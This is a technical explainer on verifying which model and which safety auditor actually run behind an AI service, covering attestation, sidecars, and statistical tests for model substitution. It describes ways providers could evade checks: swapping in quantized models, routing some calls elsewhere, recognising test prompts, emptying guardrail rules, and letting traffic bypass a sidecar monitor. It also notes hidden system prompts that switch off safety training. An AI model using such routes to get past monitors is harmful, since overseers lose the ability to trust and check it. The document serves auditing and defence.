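# Where AI models and safety auditors run, and what can be verified about them

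## Models, safety auditors and the claims made about them

A service built on a large language model usually involves more parties than its users see. One organisation trains the model, and either it or another organisation runs the model on machines that may belong to a third. Other programs check what users send and what the model returns. The company whose name is on the service may tell customers or a regulator which model produced the replies, or that every reply was checked for safety. How well it can support such claims depends on who controls the machines.

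The operator is the organisation that puts a model into a service and answers for it to others. A provider runs a model and sells access to it. The host is whoever controls the machine a program runs on, including its administrators. A relying party is whoever must decide whether to believe a claim about the service. One firm can hold several of these roles.

An insurer might have an assistant on its website. When a customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe, a language model, M, drafts a reply. Before the reply is sent, another program, G, reads the question and the draft and returns a verdict of "send" or "block". G is a safety auditor, a model or program that checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions while that model is in service. Vendors often call this a "guardrail". G could be a list of forbidden patterns, a small classifier or another language model. The insurer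 is the operator. Its customers and the insurance regulator are relying parties, as is the insurer whenever it has to rely on a provider's claim about what M is.

### Weights, hashes and signatures

M consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training that a program uses to compute each next piece of text. They are stored as ordinary files, which take up 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on cheaper hardware, but it may answer some questions differently. So "we run M" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies the file, the precision and the settings, which include the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation).

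A hash function identifies a file by turning its data, whatever the size, into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight produces an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string as the original. An insurer that has the published hash of M can check a 140-gigabyte download by hashing it and comparing 64 characters. The quantized version has a different hash, even if both files have the same name.

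To sign a statement digitally, the signer computes a signature from it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the statement since it was signed. A valid signature is evidence that the holder of the private key issued exactly these words, but not that the words are true.

Both tools work on files and messages, not on running machines, so the insurer can hash the file on the disk and still not know whether the server loaded it. Model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their models, are weaker still. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a card is a disclosure and gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

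### Three arrangements

M can run behind an external API endpoint, a network address where the insurer sends text and receives a reply. The provider holds the weights and runs the machines. G can also sit behind an endpoint, sometimes the same one. Microsoft's documentation, as of November 2025, describes a content filter for the models the company sells access to, which runs each prompt and completion through a set of classification models that check for harmful content. An insurer that buys this service gets M and G from one company. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the cluster software Kubernetes, calls this trading control for convenience.

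Alternatively, the insurer runs the programs itself in a cluster. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a cluster as a control plane plus a set of worker machines, called nodes. The control plane manages the nodes and the work on them. The work runs in containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, the smallest unit the cluster deploys is a pod, which is one or more containers that share storage and network. The insurer downloads M's weights, starts a pod that serves them, and starts G in the same pod or another one. Kubernetes schedules and isolates workloads, but it cannot check whether a prompt is acceptable or a reply leaks a password, so an operator who leaves the managed services has to build or adopt a layer that does, as the CNCF notes. The operator also has to pin the model's version, because a model downloaded under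 a label like "latest" may behave differently next month.

The remaining arrangement is a hardware-attested sidecar. A sidecar is a helper container that runs beside the main program in the same pod. Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* gives logging and security as typical uses. G fits this description because it sits next to the program that sends M's replies out and sees each reply on its way. "Hardware-attested" means that the sidecar runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's own administrators, and that the hardware signs a statement about which program it loaded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines hardware attestation as cryptographically signed evidence from hardware components about their identity, configuration and operating state. An ordinary sidecar provides no such evidence. Anyone with the right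 permissions can swap its container image, and Kubernetes will restart that container without interrupting the rest of the pod.

The insurer can choose separately for M and for G, which makes nine combinations. For example, it might rent M from a provider and run G in-house.

G's position in the flow of messages also matters. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) compares a sidecar next to one agent, a gateway through which all traffic must pass, and a listener that receives a copy of everything. The paper is about groups of AI agents that share a conversation, but the same trade-offs apply here. The gateway keeps policy and logs in one place, but adds delay and a single point of failure. The listener adds no delay, but it cannot stop a message before delivery. An insurer that uses a listener could truthfully claim that G examined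 every reply, even if a customer had already read a bad one.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on access checks for AI agents, argues roughly that where a check runs is an engineering detail. In its account, the same check protects equally well inside the application, in a sidecar or in a central gateway, as long as every action with side effects passes through it and the policy stays out of the model's reach. That seems right about protection, but somebody still has to establish whether every action passed through the check, often without access to the machine.

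### What an assurance claim consists of

An assurance claim is a statement about a running system. It has five parts: the party making the claim, the property claimed, the relying party, the supporting evidence, and the possible cheating that the claim is meant to rule out.

Suppose the insurer tells the regulator that G checked every reply in September, and hands over the log that G wrote. The claimant, the property, the audience and the evidence are clear, but the insurer hasn't said what kind of cheating the evidence is meant to rule out. If G and its log are in the insurer's cluster, the log is decent evidence that the provider didn't skip the check, because the provider can't touch the log, but it does very little to show that the insurer isn't hiding an outage, because the insurer's own administrators can edit it.

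A claim can also lose its support when the audience changes. The insurer's security team may believe the log because it knows who has the passwords, but the regulator doesn't know that. *KRAB*, a framework for scoring how well outsiders can verify systems that run in TEEs, counts a score as a public claim only if an independent party could check it. A score that rests on the builder's word, a non-disclosure agreement or private files is an internal assertion. The framework calls private use of such scores fully valid, but publishing them doesn't make them public claims.

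In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) test evidence by asking whether the audited party, its provider or its host could have altered the record without detection. They grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand.

### Five claims that come apart

The insurer might want to make any of these claims about one reply or one month of service:

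1. Identity: M, with these weights and these settings, produced the reply.
2. Execution: G ran on the reply.
3. Coverage: no reply reached a customer without passing G.
4. Data handling: the customer's text went only to the named machines, and nobody kept it longer than stated.
5. Good behaviour: M's replies are accurate and harmless, and G stops the ones that are not.

People run these together in conversation ("our model is audited"). They fail separately.

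A provider under pressure to cut costs could serve a smaller or quantized model under M's name, a cheat known as model substitution. The replacement may answer questions about burst pipes just as well, so the claim about good behaviour would still hold. But the claim about identity would be false, and the insurer's test results would describe a model that no longer answers its customers. Asking the model is not a reliable check, since Microsoft tells its customers to expect that its hosted models cannot correctly identify which model is running. The identity claim can also be false when a proof about the model is sound. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a system that proves properties of a model and its accompanying files without revealing them, and identifies a "deployment integrity gap" in its own method, where a malicious deployer can keep presenting the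 audited files while running different ones in production.

Credentials for software are a partial solution. Otsuka and colleagues separate the identity of a model (its weights), of an agent (a model configured with a prompt and tools) and of a workload (one running process or container). Mature systems for workload identity issue short-lived certificates to processes they have checked. Such a certificate shows that the container at the other end of a connection is the expected one, but does not guarantee what the container will do next.

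G can run as claimed (execution) without checking all of M's output (coverage). Suppose G checks every reply in the chat window, and then another department builds a tool that drafts letters and connects it straight to M. G's log entries remain correct, but the letters go out unchecked. Microsoft documents an exception of this kind for its content filter, which does not apply to prompts and completions that audio models such as Whisper process. If the insurer adds a voice line and assumes the filter covers it, it will have a gap that G's existing records cannot reveal.

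G can also miss part of a single reply. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that a firm hashing the pages at 3,413 public web addresses had to exclude 82 because its instrument might have read them only in part. Of those, 74 had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's reading limit. The hash of a truncated page can be correctly computed and signed, but it is evidence only about the beginning of the page. Likewise, if G reads only the first few thousand words of a long reply, its signed verdict covers only those words. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

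The claim that G ran also doesn't establish how G was configured. If its rule file has been emptied, the same program still runs on every reply but approves all of them. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) lists a hash of the guardrail configuration (system prompts, filter rules, safety policies) among the evidence that an AI workload should produce.

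The claim about data handling is independent of the claims about the model and the auditor. If G runs behind another company's endpoint, a customer who mentions her illness has told that company too, even if the right model answered and G checked every word. Microsoft runs the filter and also monitors use of its OpenAI service for signs that customers are breaking its terms, so an insurer's data claim has to account for that monitoring as well. The data claim can also be true when the other claims are false, because a sealed-off cluster leaks nothing even if it runs the wrong model and no auditor.

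The last claim, good behaviour, can be false even when the other four are true. Gosmar and Dahl tested a listening auditor on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. Simple rules alone scored an F1 of 0.38 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified, and 1 is perfect). Adding inspection by a 12-billion-weight language model raised the score to 0.86, with false alarms on 11% of the harmless messages. These figures imply that the better auditor still missed roughly 80 of the 500 attacks, and proof that it ran on every message would not have reduced that number. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so the insurer would have to do its own testing for a customer who writes in Polish.

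The first four claims concern events, which can in principle leave records that someone else can check. Good behaviour has to be tested, and the tests happen at another time, on particular copies of M and G. The identity claim links those test results to the copies in use. Without it, the regulator can learn from a good test report only how the tested copies behaved.

### Control as distinct from location

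Where M and G run matters mainly because it determines who could change the programs, or the records about them, without the relying party noticing. One can list these people for any claim. If M sits behind an ordinary endpoint and the insurer is the relying party, the list includes the provider, the provider's administrators and whoever owns the machines the provider rents. If M moves to a cluster the insurer runs, the provider is no longer on the list.

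A machine's distance is a poor guide to this list. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), from the US standards institute, defines a private cloud as one that serves a single organisation. A third party may own, manage and operate it, on or off the organisation's premises, so a contractor's administrators can control a machine in the insurer's basement.

Attestation reduces what the insurer must take on trust, even when the endpoint is distant. Suppose the provider runs M in a TEE in its own data centre, a thousand kilometres away, and the insurer's software requires a signed hardware statement before it sends any text. If the provider swaps the program, the hash in the signed statement changes, and the insurer can notice. Ordinary web security authenticates the server's name but gives no assurance about the software behind it, as Mihalcea (2026) notes in *Security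 Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*. Ritz (2026) adds in *SEAT Architecture* that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate.

How much shorter the list of parties to trust becomes depends on who vouches for the hardware. Spina and colleagues distinguish between a chain of certificates that ends at the chip maker's public key, a chain that passes through a verification service run by the cloud provider, and a verification service run by the hardware vendor. If the cloud provider's service checks the hardware report and passes on the result, anyone relying on that result must again trust the provider, at least in part.

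If the insurer's own cluster runs on rented machines, the insurer's engineers install M and G, hold the administrator accounts and speak of "our cluster". But under Mell and Grance's definition, a customer who rents processing, storage and networks controls the operating systems, storage and applications, but not the underlying infrastructure. The cloud company therefore stays on the list unless TEEs keep its administrators out.

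The regulator's position looks worse, because it has to judge the insurer's claim, and the insurer now controls M, G and the log. Moving G from a vendor's endpoint into the cluster gives the insurer better evidence but may leave the regulator with weaker evidence, since the log now comes from an interested party instead of a disinterested vendor. So no ranking of the three arrangements holds for every relying party.

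The list can get long even inside one pod. Istio is software that routes a program's traffic through a proxy in a sidecar. Its *Security Best Practices* warns that there is minimal security boundary between the program and the sidecar. The program may be able to remove the rules that redirect its traffic, or stop or replace the proxy. If the insurer puts G in such a sidecar, whoever can change the chat program can probably make replies bypass G. Records have similar dependencies. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes a tool for testing AI systems under regulators' supervision. The tool includes a tamper-evident log, but the paper says the log's value also depends on the host's clock and on who keeps the published root hash, the one string that summarises the whole log.

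A machine's location matters for the data claim because the country it is in can determine which courts may order its owner to hand over data. Using a trusted execution environment (TEE) does not change that. The identity, execution and coverage claims depend almost entirely on who controls the machine.

### Who can see what: MITRE's four perspectives

MITRE, a not-for-profit US research organisation, released the draft framework by Spina and colleagues on 16 July 2026 with the firms Fr0ntierX and Invary and the University of Kansas (MITRE, 2026). The draft is version 0.9.6, and MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* page set 31 August 2026 as the deadline for comments, so details may change. It covers systems that run in TEEs and sorts evidence into three layers: the platform (hardware and firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine), the image (the loaded software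 and models) and the runtime (what the software has done since loading). It also describes four kinds of consumer for that evidence.

| Perspective | In the insurer's case | What it wants to know | What it sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service provider | The company that owns the machines | Do my machines run known-good firmware? | Hardware reports, firmware versions | Containers, models, runtime behaviour |
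| Infrastructure tenant | The team that rents virtual machines | Is my image running on genuine hardware? | Full hardware report, hash of the virtual machine's image | Details of containers that others manage on top |
| Application operator | The team that runs M and G | Are my containers and models unmodified and behaving as expected? | Container hashes, integrity of the weights, runtime monitoring | The cloud company's internals, other tenants' work |
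| End user | The customer | Is this service in a genuine TEE, and does it stay healthy? | A hardware statement tied to her connection, optionally short status summaries | The underlying evidence |

Spina and colleagues maintain that each machine has one overall verdict and that the perspectives differ only in how much of the evidence they can see. Those differences are large. The operator's team can inspect the hash of every container and the integrity of M's weights. The customer can confirm that a genuine TEE is at the other end of her connection, and may get a summary of which workload runs there. She cannot see the container hashes, so she depends on the insurer, or on someone who checks the insurer, for the claim that G is the program it should be.

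The draft also lets each consumer declare whom it will trust in reaching the verdict. By default, a tenant working within its cloud company's trust boundary accepts that company's own verification service. An end user, who never chose the cloud company, by default accepts only certificate chains that end at the chip maker. The same machines may have to serve both, so the draft asks implementers to produce evidence that works for both.

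None of the four perspectives is a regulator's. The draft lists "compliance evidence" among the benefits of attestation for tenants and operators, which suggests that an insurance regulator would get its evidence from the insurer it supervises. The regulator would see more than the customer does, but it could check the evidence itself only if the insurer handed over enough of the underlying record.

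## A model behind an external API: what queries can show

An insurer that rents M from a provider never has the weights file, so it can't hash it, but it can send prompts and study the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) frames this as a hypothesis test. A language model's output is partly random, so for each prompt x the claimed model gives every possible answer y some probability, P(y|x). The endpoint has its own distribution, Q(y|x). The null hypothesis is that Q equals P on the kind of prompts the insurer sends. If the answers would be too unlikely under that hypothesis, the insurer rejects it and concludes that the endpoint serves something other than M.

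Such a test can flag an honest provider, and most of the tests below are set to allow such false alarms in 5% of cases. It can also pass a dishonest provider. A test's power is the probability that it flags an endpoint that serves something other than what the provider claims. If a test's power and false-alarm rate are both 5%, the insurer learns nothing from its result.

Cai and colleagues assume that the provider may try to avoid detection. It could serve a quantized M, whose answers are almost the same, or send only some of the calls to a cheaper model. It could also recognise well-known test questions and answer only those with the real M, or stop returning anything but text. Signatures, proofs and trusted hardware would change the insurer's position, but unlike queries, they need the provider's cooperation.

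### Asking the model and studying its style

Microsoft's warning about asking a model what it is seems to hold for open models too. Cai and colleagues asked four open models and their 8-bit versions identity questions, 500 times each. At best, the answers named the model family and its developer. Fewer than 5% of the answers about size or precision were right. Gemma usually identified itself as Llama when the system prompt said it was Llama, although some models occasionally contradicted such prompts and named their real developer.

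An auditor can train a text classifier to tell two models apart by the style of their answers, then run it on the endpoint's answers. Earlier work reported about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models of one series. Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to tell full-precision models from quantized ones, using 10,000 answers from each version of a model. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. So a classifier would probably detect a provider serving Mistral under Llama's name, but not one serving a quantized Llama.

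Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are little better at detecting quantization. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. An insurer might reasonably ignore a gap that small. But benchmark questions are public, so a provider can recognise them. A provider can also blame a low score on temperature, the setting for how random the answers are, if it doesn't disclose the value it uses.

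### Comparing two sets of answers

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions using only samples from each. It needs a function k that scores how similar two answers are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers have the same token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Take two answers y and y′ from the claimed model and two answers z and z′ from the endpoint, all to the same prompt. Then

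$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

This is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", M answers "yes" 80% of the time, and a cheaper model R answers "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers from M match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from R match with probability 0.52, and an answer from M matches one from R with probability 0.56. The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

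Real samples never cancel exactly, so the auditor needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce. To estimate this, the auditor can pool the two sets, split them at random, recompute the discrepancy, and repeat many times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the values from the random splits, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. The test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of quantized and watermarked models. When they compared text from entirely different models, it detected every swap outside the Llama family and about three-quarters of those within it, such as Llama 3.1 8B for 70B. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models in summer 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights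 Meta had published. The answers from one, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's do.

A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily a dishonest one. The cause could be quantization, a watermark, a decoding setting that the provider implemented wrongly, or a different model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that alters outputs. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, as the paper discloses. Its endpoints passed every test.)

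### When only some calls go to another model

Let s be the share of calls that the provider sends to R instead of M. (Cai and colleagues use the letter p for the honest share in one place and for the substituted share in another. Here s is always the substituted share.) The endpoint's distribution is then a mixture:

$$Q = (1-s)\,P + s\,R$$

Every average that one computes from Q lies a fraction s of the way from M's value to R's. MMD squares that distance, so

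$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = s^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

In the yes-or-no example with s = 0.2, the endpoint answers "yes" 76% of the time. The squared discrepancy falls by a factor of 25, from 0.08 to 0.0032.

The number of samples this requires depends on how fast the noise shrinks. *B-tests* (2013), a paper on tests of this family, notes that the standard estimate of MMD is degenerate when the two distributions are equal. Its noise therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n samples, rather than the usual 1/√n. A signal 25 times weaker then requires roughly 25 times the samples, or 6,250 answers instead of 250. A faster estimate averages over independent pairs of samples and has ordinary 1/√n noise, so the same drop in signal would require 625 times the samples.

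Cai and colleagues measured the effect while keeping the sample size fixed. They mixed answers from 8-bit versions of two 70-billion-weight Llama models into answers from the originals. At s = 0.2, power fell to about 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate. On smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from the quantized version. That is far below the median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report, though their median also covers coarser changes such as 4-bit weights.

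Differences among honest providers are a bigger obstacle than money. The most expensive single audit by Gao and colleagues cost 93 cents, and 25 times that is about $23. But suppose an honest provider runs M at a slightly higher temperature and the share of "yes" answers drops from 80% to 76%. Its distribution on this prompt is then identical to that of the provider that swaps a fifth of its calls, so an auditor can't tell them apart with any number of samples.

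### Probabilities and ranks

Some endpoints return the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. An auditor with a copy of M can run the same text through it and compare the values. Log-probabilities are much stronger evidence than text alone, because small changes to the weights change them even when the words stay the same. Cai and colleagues consider this the best of the software methods, but still not accurate enough, because the values shifted somewhat when they ran identical weights on different graphics chips or serving software. Even with the randomness turned off, the text from various API services never exactly matched their local copy's in 100 queries. Providers can also withdraw log-probabilities at any time. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 candidate tokens, and Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service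 returned none.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that needs only one text answer per prompt from the endpoint. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers on a local copy of M, then uses that copy to score all 101. To score an answer, the auditor finds each token's position in the local copy's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and averages the logarithms of those positions. The auditor then ranks the endpoint's score against the other 100, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the endpoint serves M, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven they are. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes the audit harder for a provider to recognise.

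Zhu and colleagues gave this test and MMD 100 calls each and varied s from 0 to 1. The table gives power averaged over that range, so a test that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4-bit version | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8-bit version | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit version | 0.642 | 0.625 |
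| Llama 3.2 3B | 8-bit version | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 4-bit version | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B | 8-bit version | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test is better on 4-bit models, and neither test is much use on 8-bit ones. Hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety training were far easier to detect, with the rank test averaging between 0.86 and 0.90. That result is useful to an insurer that worries more about harmful replies than about paying for higher precision than it receives.

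Zhu and colleagues also tested live endpoints. MMD flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face every time, while the rank test rarely did. MMD flagged it because the service left out a single space at the start of each answer, which shifted every position in the comparison. When they restored the space, MMD's flagging rate fell from 1.00 to 0.21.

### Allowing for honest variation

Honest providers choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, and a fair test has to pass all of these settings. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the alarm threshold high enough to pass every one. When they recalibrated MMD and the rank test in the same way, both had zero power to detect 10% substitution with 200 calls.

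Their own method uses the fact that a changed setting affects every answer slightly, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few look odd. It scores each answer by how improbable it is under a local copy of the claimed model, measured in standard deviations from what is typical. It then picks the single temperature that centres the scores of the whole batch and counts the answers that still score above 3. At s = 0.1, about 20 of 200 answers come from the substitute, and the thresholds for the count lay between 5 and 8. Counting helps because the expected number of odd answers shrinks in proportion to s, not s².

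For the main substitutes, power at 10% substitution ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. On 26 honest endpoints selling Qwen and Gemma models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. These are a company team's results for its own method, on mixtures the team built itself. The method did badly on one swap that a provider might well be tempted to make. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served on the developer's own platform with long answers and default settings, power never rose above 0.07, even at 25% substitution with 400 calls.

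One provider in the study documents that it adds its own system prompt. The method flagged this provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. These flags are false alarms if the claim being checked covers only the weights, but correct if it also covers settings, as the insurer's identity claim does.

### Where the reference comes from

All of these tests compare the endpoint with a reference. MMD needs answers known to come from M, while the rank test and *API-TAIL* need M's internal probabilities, and therefore its weights. If the model is open, the insurer can download the weights, rent a suitable machine for a few hours and build the reference itself. A closed model's weights stay with the developer and the clouds the developer has chosen, so the insurer has no independent copy to compare with.

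If the insurer buys a closed model from a reseller, it can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, did this for "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to specially chosen prompts with those of known models, and another three were suspiciously far from the official model. Models sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly at the resellers' endpoints, compared with 84% at Google's. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports, but doesn't prove, a conclusion about the hidden model.

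Using the developer's endpoint as the reference requires trusting that endpoint. When the insurer buys directly from the developer, it can only compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues point out that MMD works for this too. The insurer saves a few hundred answers in January and compares them with new ones in June. This can reveal a change, but not whether the January model was the one the provider had advertised. If the provider had been quantizing M since the first day, the two sets would match.

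### Changes at hosted endpoints

Endpoints do change without notice, sometimes because of faults rather than efforts to save money. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September of that year. On 5 August, the company's servers began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Two other faults corrupted the choice of words, and a few users who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

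Anthropic's own evaluations didn't catch this. The reasons the company gives include that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and that privacy controls kept engineers from reading the affected conversations. User complaints prompted the investigation. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, that it had found the causes.

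The misrouting would also have been hard to detect with an outside test. If misrouted requests count as substitution, s was 0.008 at the start, and the squared discrepancy was 1/15,625 of its full value. Even at 16%, it was only about 1/39. The routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server was likely to reach it again. The sampling arithmetic assumes that each call is a fresh draw, but here one customer could get many bad answers while another, perhaps the auditor, got none.

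The rate of misrouting also depended on which service customers used. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The fix for Bedrock was complete by 18 September, a day after the log marked the incident as resolved. An insurer that tested the model through one seller would have learned little about what another seller's customers were getting.

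### Version names, contracts and compliance reports

Most API replies include a model name, often with a date, but this string does not reliably identify the model because the provider's software writes it into the reply. *The name is not the model*, a single-author experiment from June 2026, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the same 100 harmful requests through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards calls to many providers. Eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of the requests on OpenRouter and 12% at Google. The author then turned off OpenRouter's automatic fallback to other providers and fixed the route. Two routes that returned the same dated version string still had different compliance rates, about 27% and a few percent. Under that string, the rate on OpenRouter also fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days.

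This test used one model and 100 prompts, and 36 of the individual decisions flipped between two runs. OpenRouter's labels are the only evidence of which route each call took. The gap could come from a hidden system prompt rather than different weights. But a caller who had recorded only the version string would have had no reason to expect these differences.

A contract can oblige the provider to serve a stated version at a stated precision and to give notice before changing it. This gives the provider a valuable incentive to comply, but the insurer has to detect a breach before it can enforce anything, and for that it would still depend on the tests above. A statistical flag from those tests is weak evidence in a dispute because it has several innocent explanations. A right to inspect the machines would do more than contractual promises to support the claim that the provider is serving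 the stated model.

A customer must also be able to find the other party. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who gave no clear information about their identity, and four had shut down by the time of writing. Developers' terms prohibit this kind of resale, so a customer could hardly turn to the developer instead.

In a SOC 2 report, a common type of compliance report in the cloud business, an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on a provider's controls, such as who can log in and how staff approve changes. The fuller version also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. The firm starts from management's description of the system and tests samples of records, so the report is relevant to the identity claim only if that description includes a control over which weights go into service. The report also covers a period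 that has already ended. Well-run controls can miss faults like Anthropic's, which came from changes that staff had deployed in the ordinary way.

Some assurances are supported only by the provider's word. In its postmortem, Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The statement deserves some weight, because the company has a reputation to lose and published an unusual amount of detail, but the insurer can report it to the regulator only as Anthropic's claim.

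### A safety auditor bought as an API

All of this also applies to G when the insurer buys it from a vendor, but queries provide less evidence about G than about M. A reply from M contains hundreds of tokens, each carrying some information about the model that produced it, while G returns only a one-word verdict, perhaps with a score. If G is a closed product, there is also no reference copy to compare it with.

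The insurer can still plant test messages whose correct verdict it knows. Suppose G is known to block 84% of a certain kind of attack, and the vendor replaces it with a cheaper model that blocks 70%. Using a simple test of proportions with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the insurer needs about 50 planted attacks to detect the change. If the vendor sends only a fifth of the calls to the cheaper model, the overall block rate drops to 81.2% and the insurer needs about 1,100. The planted messages have to be new and look like real traffic, or the vendor could recognise them.

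Harmless messages are nearly useless for testing whether the vendor runs G. If one reply in a thousand deserves blocking, a vendor could return "send" for everything without running G and be right 99.9% of the time, so a month of sensible verdicts is poor evidence for the execution claim. The insurer can check coverage more easily, because its own software makes the calls and it can compare the number of calls with the number of replies it sent. The vendor's invoice gives the regulator a second count from a party with no obvious reason to help the insurer, although it would show only how many texts arrived, not what anyone did with them.

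When M and G sit behind the same endpoint, the insurer may not know which of them stopped a message. In the Gemini experiment, about a tenth of the refusals on one route cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the author's prompt. The author couldn't tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer had added it. Switching off Google's documented content filters barely changed how often the model complied. An insurer that attributed the refusals to those filters would have given its regulator the wrong explanation for a safe result, and would have had no warning if the real cause went away.

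## Evidence that can be attached to a remote answer

A statistical test needs many answers, and its result describes the endpoint in general. When a customer disputes what the insurer's assistant told her about a burst pipe, the insurer needs evidence about that one reply. Several techniques can attach evidence to a single reply. They range from the least demanding, which works without the provider's knowledge, to the most demanding, which requires the provider to prove that its arithmetic was correct.

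### Notarised transcripts

The insurer's software connects to the provider over TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses, and the provider's certificate shows the insurer which server it has reached. The regulator can't rely on a saved copy of that session, because after the opening handshake both ends encrypt and authenticate messages with the same secret keys. The insurer could write a reply itself and use those keys to encrypt and authenticate it exactly as the provider would.

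In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) address this with TLSNotary, an existing tool that adds a separate server, called a notary, to the connection. The notary and the insurer's software jointly run the client's end of the session through multi-party computation, a family of methods for computing a result from inputs that the parties keep secret from each other. Neither can complete the session alone, and only the insurer sees the text. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a short string that fixes its contents without revealing them. The insurer can then show the regulator the question and the reply while hiding its API key, and the regulator checks them against the notary's signature and the server's public key. The provider sees an ordinary TLS session and doesn't have to change anything.

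This evidence is mainly useful to parties who distrust the operator. Grigor and colleagues treat whoever runs the software around the model as malicious and assume the API provider behaves correctly. A notarised transcript can show the regulator that the insurer didn't invent or edit M's reply. It shows which server sent the reply, but not what ran behind it. In their benchmarks, Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through an endpoint at the company RedPill, so a transcript of those calls would name RedPill's server, not OpenAI's.

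Their measurements used a fixed request of 500 bytes and a reply of about 1,000 bytes, repeated over a 32-message conversation. The figures in brackets are multiples of the direct call.

| Model | Direct call | First notarised message | 32nd notarised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
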